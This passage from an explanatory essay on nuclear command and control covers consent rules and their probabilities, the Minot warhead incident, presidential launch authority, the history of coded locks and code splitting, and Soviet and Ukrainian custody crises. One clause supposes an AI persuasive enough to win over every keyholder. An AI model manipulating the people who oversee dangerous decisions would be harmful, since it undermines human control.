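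If a third keyholder is added and any two can release the weapon, the probability of wrongful release is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. A proper request fails only if at least two keyholders are unavailable, which has probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.007. In general, if each of n keyholders independently wrongly consents with probability p, the probability that at least k do so is the sum of C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n.

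A *common cause*, such as a forged order, a false warning of attack or an AI persuasive enough to win over each keyholder, could sway everyone at once. If this happens with probability 0.01, and W is the probability of wrongful release without it, the new probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × W.

| Rule | Wrongful release | Blocked rightful release | Wrongful release with common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0199 |
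| Two of two | 0.0001 | 0.0975 | 0.0101 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.0103 |
| Three of three | 0.000001 | 0.143 | 0.0100 |
| Three of five | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.0100 |

Once the common cause is included, two keyholders are about as likely to release the weapon wrongly as one seemed to be before. A second keyholder still helps, because a lone keyholder would face the common cause too, but adding him only halves the risk instead of dividing it by a hundred. Further keyholders add almost nothing. Requiring a third person's consent would remove about 1% of the remaining risk, whereas halving the likelihood of the common cause would remove about half.

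If each crew in the missile squadron needs both its members and a launch needs two of the five crews, the same invented figures give a probability of about 0.0000001 for wrongful release and about 0.0004 for blocked release. Both are lower than for any rule in the table. But the common cause again raises the probability of wrongful release to about 0.01.

If keyholders share only a tenth of their errors, a two-of-two rule lets through about 0.11% of improper requests, eleven times as many as it would if their errors were independent. Engineers have the same problem with redundant components. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, write that such components rarely fail independently, although adding one generally reduces the risk of failure.

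These probabilities also apply to a single request. Someone who could make a hundred independent attempts against a two-of-two rule would have about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, so a refusal should raise an alarm as well as stop the release.

### Sagan's case against redundancy

The calculation so far assumes that adding people does not change how the others behave. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that it can. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints much of his argument, which describes three ways redundancy can backfire.

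An extra component can cause a failure that disables all the others. Sagan gives the example of a jet engine that explodes or catches fire, and assumes that 40% of engine failures would disable the other engines too. If engine failures are rare, a two-engine aircraft would then crash about 80% as often as a single-engine one, but a three-engine aircraft would crash about 20% more often. Adding guards carries an equivalent danger, because a new recruit may be working for the attackers.

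People may also do a job less carefully when they know that others share it. Sagan calls this "social shirking" and points out that guards, unlike spare engines, are aware of one another.

Finally, people who feel safer may take greater risks. Sagan explains the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Engineers feared that cold weather would stop a rubber seal in the booster rocket from working. Managers who had favoured a delay changed their minds after an official reminded them of a second seal, but the cold affected both.

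Only part of this argument applies to keyholders. An extra guard has access to the thing he guards, but an extra keyholder whose consent is required cannot release anything alone. Adding him makes wrongful release more likely only if the others become more careless or take greater risks. But carelessness can cancel the benefit. If two officers rely on each other, and each one's chance of wrongly consenting rises from 0.01 to 0.1, together they are no safer than one careful officer.

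In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that nobody knew how strong these effects were. In Sagan's model of shirking, each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn showed that if each new guard instead reduces his colleagues' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, a larger force quickly becomes almost fully effective. He also pointed out that a larger force can assign two people to any task where a single traitor could cause a catastrophe.

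Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Infiltrators could make adding guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. Greater risk-taking did not backfire by itself, though it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, but contains no data on real guards. At CISAC's 2017 panel *Insider Threats*, Sagan said his exchange with Bunn had made both of them realize how little good empirical work on insider threats existed.

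Yellman (2006), who thought Sagan had overstated the dangers, distinguished between failures that spread from one component to another and failures that share an outside cause. For keyholders, the two kinds of failure need different remedies. Stopping keyholders from conferring helps if one might persuade the other, but it does nothing if both might believe the same false report. In that case, they need separate sources of information.

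### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007, an Air Force B-52 carried six nuclear warheads from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without anyone on board knowing. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles between the two bases after removing their warheads. The missiles travelled on two pylons, six-missile racks mounted one under each wing.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a schedule change. Staff at Minot replaced one of the two chosen pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the documents crews used for their daily work. The crews therefore collected the original pylon, whose missiles still had their warheads.

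Four groups should have caught the error: the crew that opened the storage shelter, the crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. Missiles with and without warheads look the same from outside, so each group had to check what was inside. The first crew did not check properly, and the trailer was already being hitched to the tow vehicle while they inspected the missiles. Raaberg, who led the Air Force's investigation, found that the B-52's navigator looked at only one missile, on the pylon whose missiles had no warheads.

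The missiles then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. A crew coming to tow them away followed the proper procedure and found the warheads. Senator Carl Levin, opening the hearing in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), said that more than 36 hours passed before anyone missed the warheads.

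If each of the four groups had independently failed one time in ten, all four would have failed together only once in 10,000 movements, so a common cause is a better explanation than bad luck. The schedule listed the pylon for transport, and everyone therefore assumed that its missiles were harmless. There is also evidence of shirking. Raaberg wrote that the staff responsible for scheduling and supervision "trusted each other, but never verified" what they were told.

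The evidence that redundancy encouraged risk-taking is weaker. The Defense Science Board found that crews had taken shortcuts to save time. The Air Force had also dropped the signed handover, in which each crew checked serial numbers, for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles. The Board blamed a decline in attention to nuclear work since the end of the Cold War, though people may have relaxed one check because others remained.

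Minot therefore supports Sagan's first two concerns better than his third. It does not show that fewer checks would have been safer, since another check found the warheads. The Board's remedies addressed how the checks had failed. It recommended storing nuclear weapons separately from missiles without warheads, which would remove a source of confusion common to every crew. Because people could skip an inspection unnoticed, the Board also wanted to bring back the signed handover, which would require a crew to formally accept a weapon before it changed hands.

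The failure also gave no one the ability to use the weapons. Raaberg reported that the B-52's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, though it could have dropped them in an emergency.

### Authentic orders and lawful orders

Even if a launch crew makes every check correctly, it learns only that its order is authentic. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane President. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

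One reasonable argument against letting crews decide is that they know little about the situation behind an order. Another is that if each crew made its own judgement, neither the President nor an enemy could be sure that a valid order would produce a launch. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, thinks most people would agree that a soldier in a silo should not make this judgement, but asks who should.

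Heads of Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, have suggested that senior officers would refuse an unlawful order. Wellerstein doubts that this is enough. The laws of war leave much room for interpretation, and the United States holds that they permit many uses of nuclear weapons, so a disastrous order might well be legal. He also inferred from a Senate hearing in 2017 that the military had no formal procedure for dealing with a President who insisted.

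A two-person rule in the launch centre can stop a rogue officer, but the Air Force trains both officers to obey a genuine order, however terrible. In terms of the calculation above, such an order is a common cause that the designers deliberately built in.

### A second consent for the President

No two-person rule applies to the President, who can decide to use nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement. He proves his identity to a duty officer at the Pentagon by answering a challenge from a code card. William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, has confirmed that the Secretary mainly gives advice and that a determined President could bypass him, although many people have assumed that the Secretary must consent.

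The argument for requiring a second person's consent starts from the concern that a President might make a terrible decision. Sceptics reply that no President has done so under the present system, and that Cold War presidents several times restrained more aggressive generals. Wellerstein answers that past success is a poor guarantee. He also objects to reducing the danger to a President who suddenly goes mad, since mental illness can be subtle and a sane President with belligerent advisers can misjudge a crisis.

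Informal refusal is not a reliable safeguard. Some of the many people who must carry out an order might refuse, but military discipline makes obedience much more likely, as Lewis and Tertrais argue. Relying on a general to refuse also gives the military a veto over an elected leader, which is hard to reconcile with civilian control. Wellerstein asks why people who are counting on a veto do not make it formal.

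A second official must also judge independently, which depends partly on who that official is. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed that the Attorney General certify that an order is legal. Under a plan by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, the military would carry out an order only if the two officials first in line to replace the President, usually the Vice President and the Speaker of the House, also agreed to it. This plan offers more independence, because the President can dismiss the Attorney General but not the Vice President or the Speaker. However, all of these officials would probably rely on the same source of information as the President, and CSIS stresses that whoever supplies that information has enormous influence.

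The delay may be unacceptable because an attack might leave only minutes to respond. An enemy might also try to prevent retaliation by killing one of the people who must consent. Under the invented figures above, requiring the President and two others to agree would block about 14% of proper orders. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter would therefore return sole authority to the President if the others could not be reached in a reasonable time. This reduces the incentive to attack a keyholder, but a broken communications link would then remove the safeguard.

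Several bills have tried to avoid delay by requiring congressional approval only for the first use of nuclear weapons. Wellerstein regards them as a disguised ban on first use, since he doubts that even their sponsors expect Congress to approve it. He also points out that they leave some dangerous decisions to the President alone, such as how to respond to nuclear terrorism or to a single missile from a small state.

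The objection that a second consent would take too long is strong when hundreds of missiles may be on their way, and a second keyholder looking at the same warning would add little anyway. The objection is much weaker when the President has hours to decide, which can happen after a small nuclear attack as well as before a first strike. A better rule would require a second consent whenever there is time to seek it, regardless of who used nuclear weapons first. Someone other than the President would have to decide whether there was time, because otherwise a President who wanted to act alone could declare an emergency.

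## Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected American nuclear weapons at NATO bases in Europe. The physicist Harold Agnew, from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went along as an adviser. The weapons were legally in American custody, but many were mounted on fighters owned and flown by allied air forces. Garwin (2015), in *Harold M. Agnew*, writes that the safeguard against a German pilot taking off to start a war on his own was a lone American soldier, who stood at the end of the runway with an automatic rifle and orders to shoot.

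Agnew later told conference audiences about one of these sentries. In the admittedly hazy version in Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos*, the sentry, an 18-year-old with a carbine, said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

In a letter of February 1961, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) warned President Kennedy of unauthorized use and accidental explosions under a "fictional" system of custody. Its members had visited more than fifteen installations in eight countries. Chet Holifield, the congressman who led the trip, feared sabotage and espionage in countries with unstable governments, and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". A pilot in an aircraft with a working bomb already had the weapon, so a sentry would have needed force to stop him.

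### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Agnew found a possible remedy at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes Sandia's idea for a switch inside the weapon that would close only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. Agnew saw that such a switch could keep a weapon under American control even when an ally held it. Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation had called for a coded lock in 1958, but according to Garwin, Agnew did not learn of this until 2012.

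Many officers opposed the idea. Bellovin (2004) reports in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* that they resented the suggestion that American soldiers could not be trusted and feared that locks would make the weapons less reliable. Some of the official studies that followed the inspection concluded that locks were unnecessary because ordinary security was enough. The services also objected to the original name, which Stevens gives as "Prescribed Action Link". Garwin remembers the first word as "preventive" and Bellovin has "prohibited", but all three agree that it became "permissive".

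Kennedy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. His formal decision came on 6 June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had set out four possible aims for a lock, in order of increasing technical difficulty:

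1. Stop a single deranged person from using the weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make the weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. He left the legal question aside. He wrote that engineers could not make a seized weapon useless until they had developed one that destroyed itself when someone tampered with the lock.

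Wiesner also gave Kennedy five options for which weapons to lock. The narrowest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft ready for immediate take-off. The widest covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those in Britain and those for American carrier aircraft in European waters. Wiesner estimated that the widest option would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose it. Garwin, who helped push the programme through, recalls a later estimate of $140 million, based on 7,000 weapons at $20,000 each.

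Kennedy's choice went further than the inspectors had wanted. At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that September, Holifield said that locks might cause needless delay on American ships, where Americans had sole control of the weapons. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. But he feared that American troops would be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed a headquarters or communications failed.

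Holifield had seen some grounds for this fear, since one base relied on commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. But as Wiesner had written, a code could go wherever an order could, so troops who could not receive a code could not receive an order to fire either. Lemnitzer's objection is therefore strongest for commanders with predelegated authority, who would not be waiting for an order.

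The disagreement was partly about whom the locks should restrain. Holifield and Lemnitzer had allies and saboteurs in mind, whereas Kennedy's order also covered American officers. There was some reason to worry about American officers. Bellovin quotes a general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, and worried that Power was "not stable" and could launch his force. But the order did not cover Power's bombers and long-range missiles, because they were not assigned to NATO.

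### How the locks developed

The details of PALs are secret, but their main features are public. A PAL prevents a weapon from being armed until it receives the right code. Later types also limit the number of wrong attempts and disable the weapon if someone tampers with it. Garwin writes that a weapon disabled by wrong codes would have to be remanufactured.

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
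| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits, later four | Interim lock for weapons that were hard to refit |
| Category A | Four digits | Electromechanical lock for missile warheads, with a portable device for entering the code |
| Category B | Four digits | Lock for bombs, which crews could operate from some cockpits; later models limited wrong attempts |
| Category C | Six digits | Disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts |
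| Category D | Six digits | Accepted several codes, for different groups of weapons, for training or for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Partly or wholly electronic, with stronger protection against tampering |

The sources differ on some details. One gives Category A a five-digit code, and most omit Category C, which may have been a late version of Category B.

Longer codes and limits on attempts both make a lock harder to open by guessing. If a lock with a four-digit code allows five attempts, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of opening it. The chance falls to 1 in 200,000 with six digits and 1 in 200 billion with twelve. These figures assume that whoever set the code chose it at random and kept it secret.

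Sandia produced the first locks quickly. Stevens writes that kits for missiles reached Air Force units about seven months after the money became available. In March 1963, the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the programme one of the government's most urgent. Later progress was much slower. During the 1974 crisis between Greece and Turkey, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs. Bellovin reports that half of the locks in use were still mechanical in 1981.

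### Safety devices and locks on launchers

Nuclear weapons also contain devices that prevent an accidental explosion. Some block arming until sensors detect the acceleration and free fall of a real flight, while others require a distinctive electrical signal that shows a person intends to arm the weapon. Bellovin notes that the pattern of this signal is unclassified. It only has to be one that a fire, crash or short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. A PAL code has to be secret because it must stop people as well as accidents.

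Sandia kept safety devices and PALs separate, partly because they should allow arming at different times. A safety device should allow it as late as possible, preferably after the crew is irrevocably committed to the target, whereas a PAL should allow it soon after a proper order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. Stevens gives an example in which the demands of readiness weakened safety. One type of bomb had an improved safety device, but the ageing F-4 fighters that carried it could not send the necessary signal in flight. The Air Force chose to disable the device when crews loaded the bombs, so the aircraft stood on alert without one of the bomb's two main safety features. A working PAL would not have made up for this, because PALs are designed to prevent unauthorized use rather than accidental detonation.

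Coded locks other than permissive action links (PALs) prevent the launch of a missile or the release of a bomb. On B-1 bombers on nuclear alert, crews unlocked the PALs before take-off but could not release the weapons until they received another code. Blair and colleagues write that technicians unlock the PALs on American warheads before fitting them to land-based and submarine missiles. The PAL therefore protects these warheads in storage and transit. After they are fitted, preventing an unauthorized launch depends on the launch crews and their separate unlock codes.

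### Separation by information

When the AEC kept the capsules, a bomber commander in England lacked a metal part that his bombs needed to work. A commander whose bombs have PALs can store, guard and load a complete weapon, but he cannot use it without the code. Ukraine was in a similar position after 1991, when it had Soviet missiles on its territory but not the codes to launch them.

Keeping a code rather than the warheads themselves avoids the serious risk that the custodians become a second army. The code holder still needs protection, but cannot attack anyone with the code. The holder can be a small civilian office, whose members would gain no weapon by conspiring among themselves. A code can also be sent across an ocean by radio in seconds, whereas an aircraft carrying capsules took hours.

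Codes are harder to keep track of than capsules. A count will reveal a missing capsule, but it won't reveal that someone has copied a code and left the original in its safe. After a false alarm, a custodian can take back a capsule, but a commander who has read a code can still use it until technicians change the lock. Donald Cotter, one of the Sandia engineers behind the PAL, later wrote that distributing the codes too widely could weaken control, while keeping them in too few places could let an enemy destroy them all.

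With coded locks, the always/never dilemma applies to the distribution of codes as well as weapons. Codes are easier to redistribute than weapons, because a government can keep them in the capital in peacetime and send them to commanders in a crisis without moving any warheads. This makes it easier to delay handing over the ability to fire, but also easier to hand it over in a panic.

### Why the military accepted the locks

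The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. This is probably true of a single weapon in a known place, since any lock adds a step before use. It is less clear for an arsenal, because locks affect where a government is willing to put its weapons. Commanders can spread locked weapons among many bases, where more may survive an attack, without giving up as much control.

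This advantage helped change the military's mind. Garwin mentions an Air Force commander who realized that PALs would let him deploy his weapons more widely. Bellovin writes that the generals accepted PALs because they could place tactical weapons near the front with less fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them. But dispersal helps only if the codes arrive in time. If one headquarters holds all the codes, an enemy could disable the force by destroying that headquarters, without having to find the scattered weapons.

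This parallels Sagan's concern that people who feel safer take greater risks. Kennedy had stopped the dispersals because he thought the weapons insecure, and the promise of locks helped to restart the dispersals. If the National Security Archive's account is right, plans for the locks were enough, although most weapons would have had to wait a year or more to get them. The locks made each dispersed weapon more secure, but they also helped to justify dispersing more weapons, which exposed more of them to accidents and capture. The early locks offered only partial protection against capture.

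The equipment also caused some of the trouble that officers had feared. The batteries and chargers for the portable devices became unreliable, so a unit could have the right code and still be unable to enter it. Sandia sent engineers to Europe to help the units that used the devices.

### Minuteman and the eight zeros

The best-known criticism of American coded locks is that the Air Force set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, made the claim in 2004. He wrote that Strategic Air Command had feared a real code would delay a launch. Until 1977, according to Blair, crews following the launch checklist had to make sure that every digit on the locking panel was zero. The Air Force later denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

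Blair's account is credible, but the public evidence does not settle whether it is correct. He had done the job and described a specific routine, and the motive he suggests fits the services' general dislike of locks. However, his account is one man's memory of events some 30 years earlier, and Bellovin repeats the claim without giving separate evidence for it. Blair may also have misunderstood what the panel was for, in which case both he and the Air Force could be partly right.

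Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons assigned to NATO, and Minuteman missiles were in the United States. A common version of the story, in which generals defied the order by choosing a useless code, is therefore wrong. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 the department was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on locks for these missiles. In addition, the lock that Blair described controlled the missile's launch and was not a PAL in the warhead.

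If Blair was right, the launch crews would have had everything they needed to fire the missiles without anything from outside. A launch would still have taken two crews of two officers each, so no officer could have started a war alone. The lock would have worked as its engineers intended but added no protection, because the organization it was meant to restrain had also chosen the code. The remedy would have been to let somebody outside Strategic Air Command choose the code and check that it was in use, rather than to make the code longer.

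### Navies and Britain

The US Navy's weapons at sea had no PALs for decades, although Kennedy had chosen the option for installing them that included carrier aircraft in European waters. A ship at sea is much harder to capture than a base near a border, and no foreign pilots had access to the weapons. A submarine launch also required several keys, an elaborate procedure and most of the crew, so a rogue captain would have needed a lot of help.

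Communication was a further difficulty, especially with submarines. Bellovin notes that the extremely low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines carried about one bit a minute. A random twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so sending it would take about 40 minutes, not counting any message to prove it was genuine. A submarine could receive messages faster nearer the surface, but it was more likely to be discovered there. Missile submarines exist largely to retaliate after an enemy has destroyed everything else, and they could not do so if the enemy's first strike also killed the only people with the codes.

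These arguments are strong against making a submarine wait for a code that only the capital has, but weaker against coded locks in general, since several separate headquarters could keep copies of the code. The Navy eventually accepted a coded system for its missile submarines and had it in place by 1997. It now relies on the unlock codes that Blair and colleagues describe.

Britain continued to rely on its officers rather than on coded locks. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Navy had resisted proposals for such locks in the 1960s, arguing that it would be "invidious" to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. Britain's last air-dropped nuclear bombs, which the Royal Air Force withdrew in 1998, had a simple key instead of a coded lock. British submarine crews can still launch without a code from London.

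Britain had better reasons than its officers' pride for going without coded locks. Its armed forces had obeyed civilian governments for centuries, and a surprise attack on London might have killed everyone who could send a code. Britain also had few submarines, so it needed every one to be able to fire. But trusting officers mainly deals with the danger of disloyalty. A loyal captain who has lost contact with London might wrongly conclude that his country is under attack, and his sense of duty could then make him more likely to fire. Britain in effect accepted some risk of this error to be more certain of retaliation.

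### Who holds the codes

A PAL shifts power over a weapon from people who hold it without the code to whoever has the code. The lock does not determine who that should be. Wiesner explained in his memorandum for the White House that officers at any level of command could hold the numbers. If necessary, the American custodian with the unit could have the combination himself, which would make the weapons as ready as they were without locks. The lock would then still stop an ally who did not know the code, but not the custodian or anyone who could persuade or force him to reveal it.

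Despite Feaver and Geers's objection, a government can combine predelegation with coded locks by giving a commander the code along with advance permission to use the weapons, but the lock then no longer restrains him.

Bellovin points out that the codes on the President's card do not unlock weapons. Air Force bases have kept encrypted copies of the PAL codes, which do. The President therefore relies on military staff to send the means of unlocking the weapons. His protection against staff doing so without his order depends on how they store the codes and how many people must agree to release them.

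The United States could have given the codes to a civilian agency, as it had given the capsules to the AEC. This would have restored separate custody without the AEC's problem of moving parts around the world. But the codes stayed within the military chain of command. PALs moved control from the people beside the weapon to people higher up, so they protect strongly against a rogue pilot or a captured depot, but much less against the senior commanders whose staffs hold the codes.

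A government has to divide the code to divide this power. With the four-digit mechanical locks, two people could each know two digits. This is simple, but it leaves each person with only 100 possible codes to try instead of 10,000. A better method gives the first person a random number from 0 to 9,999 and the second person the number that must be added to it to produce the code, keeping only the last four digits of the sum. If the code is 7315, the shares could be 4820 and 2495. Neither person learns anything about the code from one share, because all 10,000 codes remain equally likely.

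The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 that extends this to any k-of-n rule. For a two-of-three rule, the designer treats the code as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, chooses the slope at random and gives each keyholder a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so the code. One point is compatible with every possible code, because a line can run from it to any height on the axis. If k keyholders must agree, the designer uses a random polynomial of degree k − 1 instead of a line. The calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a prime number, so that a single point reveals nothing about the code. The public record does not show whether any PAL uses such a method.

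The keyholders must still combine their shares somewhere. If the lock accepts each share separately and combines them internally, no officer has to see the whole code. The keyholders must also be free to refuse. If they all answer to the same general, he can still make the decision alone by ordering each of them to enter a share.

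## Separate custody in other nuclear states and in crises

No part of the American armed forces has tried to overthrow the government since 1945, so the American record cannot show how separate custody holds up in a coup or a civil war. In *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, a collection of case studies, Sokolski and Tertrais (2013) count four of the nine states that built nuclear weapons (China, France, Pakistan and the Soviet Union) as having gone through political crises severe enough to affect control of them. The count leaves out Israel, which has never acknowledged its arsenal. None of these crises has yet put nuclear weapons on different sides of a civil war (Farley 2023), though some came fairly close.

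### The Soviet custodians

The Soviet security police kept the country's first warheads. Custody later passed to the 12th GUMO, a dedicated directorate of the defence ministry. Its staff kept warheads in purpose-built stores, some beside military bases and some at a distance, and released them to the forces on orders from higher authorities. Long-range missiles on alert had their warheads fitted, but a commander of bombers or short-range missiles normally had no warheads until the directorate handed them over.

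Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the Soviet chapter in the collection, describes a first crisis at Baku in January 1990. Azerbaijani nationalists reportedly attacked a unit that held nuclear weapons for air defence. According to one journalist, the unit held out only because its superiors had told it in advance to dig trenches. Bombers had come to a nearby airfield to carry warheads to Russia. A crowd of civilians occupied the runway, and word came that armed men were on their way in trucks or buses. The lead bomber's crew fired its cannon into the concrete, moving the line of fire towards the crowd until people ran, and the bombers took off.

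The airfield story comes from an anonymous participant who spoke in 1991, though a source in another agency confirmed the outline. Sokov cannot tell whether the reports describe two attacks or three. According to one report, nationalists fought for a day to seize nuclear torpedoes from a naval base. He doubts that the torpedoes were there, because the Soviet Navy had no serious enemy in the Caspian Sea.

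The scare persuaded Moscow to pull tactical weapons out of almost every outlying republic, probably by the spring of 1991. This put the warheads in fewer and better guarded stores, which made theft harder. But officers chose destinations in a hurry, some stores held more warheads than the safety rules allowed, and record-keeping suffered, which made any theft harder to notice.

### The coup of August 1991

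On 18 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the chairman of the KGB, isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea. At 4:32 p.m. they cut his communications, including the link to his *Cheget*, the portable console from which he could authorize a nuclear launch. He was without the link for about 73 hours.

Yazov and the chief of the general staff held the two other consoles, which normally let them confer with the president and advise him. If he was out of contact for long enough while the system was on heightened alert, they could authorize a launch themselves. The designers wanted the arsenal to remain usable if the country lost its leader, but the system could not distinguish a president who had died from one whose telephone the KGB had cut off. Sokov thinks that only three people had to collude to take over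 the system: the KGB chairman, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. He thinks they could have ordered retaliation if the early warning system had reported an attack, but is unsure whether they could have launched without such a report.

The coup also tested the warheads' custodians. On the morning of 19 August the plotters ordered a higher state of alert. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, later recalled that staff of the 12th GUMO loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft, for the first time he could remember. The crews received one envelope with arming codes and another with their targets, and had to be ready to take off within an hour of an order. An hour later the requirement was relaxed to four hours.

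This account rests on one man's memory, and little else is known about how the directorate behaved. If he was right, the custodians gave complete weapons to the air force on the orders of men who were trying to overthrow the president. The custodians had their own staff, stores and procedures, separate from the air force's, but their chain of command ended with Yazov, who was part of the coup.

According to the introduction to Sokolski and Tertrais, the heads of the three strategic services decided to cut the plotters out of the nuclear command system. The commander of the rocket forces also visibly lowered the alert level of his mobile missiles, allegedly to reassure Washington. Sokov agrees that these commanders did not support the coup, but he thinks the alert order bypassed them. The head of the air force openly defied the plotters but could not stop the order from reaching Khabarovsk.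 His defiance might have mattered more if the plotters had wanted a launch, but as far as anyone knows they did not.

Afterwards the government removed the president's bodyguards, and later government communications, from KGB control so that no single official could isolate him again. It left the two military consoles where they were. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian specialist on nuclear policy, later unsuccessfully proposed moving one of them to the prime minister.

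### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, its nuclear warheads were in four new states, and the officers guarding them had to decide which government to obey. Ukraine gave up its tactical weapons by May 1992, after pausing for some weeks. Local officials in a few places tried to stop the removal, but RFE/RL's *‘The Russians Worked Fast’* explains that some military hierarchies in Ukraine still reported to Moscow, and the soldiers obeyed their commanders.

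The strategic weapons, which Time magazine put at 1,650 warheads, stayed longer. In April 1992 Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, placed the strategic forces in the country under Ukrainian administrative command, and by the end of that month their officers had sworn allegiance to Ukraine. The warheads' custodians took longer to do so. Two storage units at air bases took the oath in May 1992, and the rest did not finish until 1993. Before the change, the 12th GUMO had ordered target data erased from the warheads of air-launched cruise missiles. By 1993 Ukraine had custody of both launchers and warheads but, in Sokov's account, lacked the codes to arm them.

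The official history of the U.S. Defense Threat Reduction Agency, quoted by the Cato Institute, places the preplanned launch codes in the rocket army's own underground command centres and only the authority to launch in Moscow. The common statement that "the codes were in Moscow" is therefore a little too simple. If the history is correct, Ukraine was kept from using its missiles partly by the obedience of officers who were already inside the country.

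Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had inherited Gorbachev's console and was supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over a special conference telephone before using nuclear weapons. They could not stop him if he went ahead, even if he used missiles on their soil. Ukrainian officials talked about installing equipment to block such a launch, which would have given their president a veto instead of only a right to be consulted.

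How long would the missing codes have held Ukraine back? Three estimates are available:

| Source of the estimate | What Ukraine would have achieved | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian officers, in Time | Breaking the codes | 6 to 12 months |
| Rocket force experts, in Sokov's chapter | Operational control | 9 months |
| Western analysts, in Euromaidan Press | Complete operational control | 12 to 18 months |

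None of these estimates is very solid. Russian officers had a motive to sound the alarm, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023) does not name its analysts, and the estimates measure slightly different things. But all are shorter than the time Ukraine had, so a determined Ukrainian government could probably have bypassed the locks in time. About 20 months passed between May 1992, when the first custodians changed sides, and January 1994, when Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to give up the weapons. The last warheads left Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan only in 1996, according to the Belfer Center.

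In late 1991 Ukraine's general staff studied whether the arsenal could deter Russia. The missiles could not hit anything closer than the Urals, so Moscow was too close to target, and retargeting them would have required data and command systems that Ukraine didn't have. Ukraine would also have needed an industry to maintain and replace warheads. The study concluded that taking control of the arsenal was possible in principle but advised against it, although an institute in Kharkiv probably kept working on the problem until the end of 1992.

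The new states also faced foreign pressure. Washington made clear that it would judge them largely by whether they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Russian military officials warned that interference with the command systems of strategic forces abroad would be a direct military threat to Russia, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The value of a lock that holds for nine months therefore depends on what its owner can do in that time. Russia and the United States could do a great deal because they were strong, knew where the warheads were, and wanted the same outcome. An owner who could not apply pressure would have gained only a delay.

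### The generals' revolt in Algeria

France tested its first nuclear devices at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara, while fighting a war over Algerian independence. In April 1961 it was preparing a fourth test when four generals who opposed independence seized Algiers, backed by about 25,000 troops.

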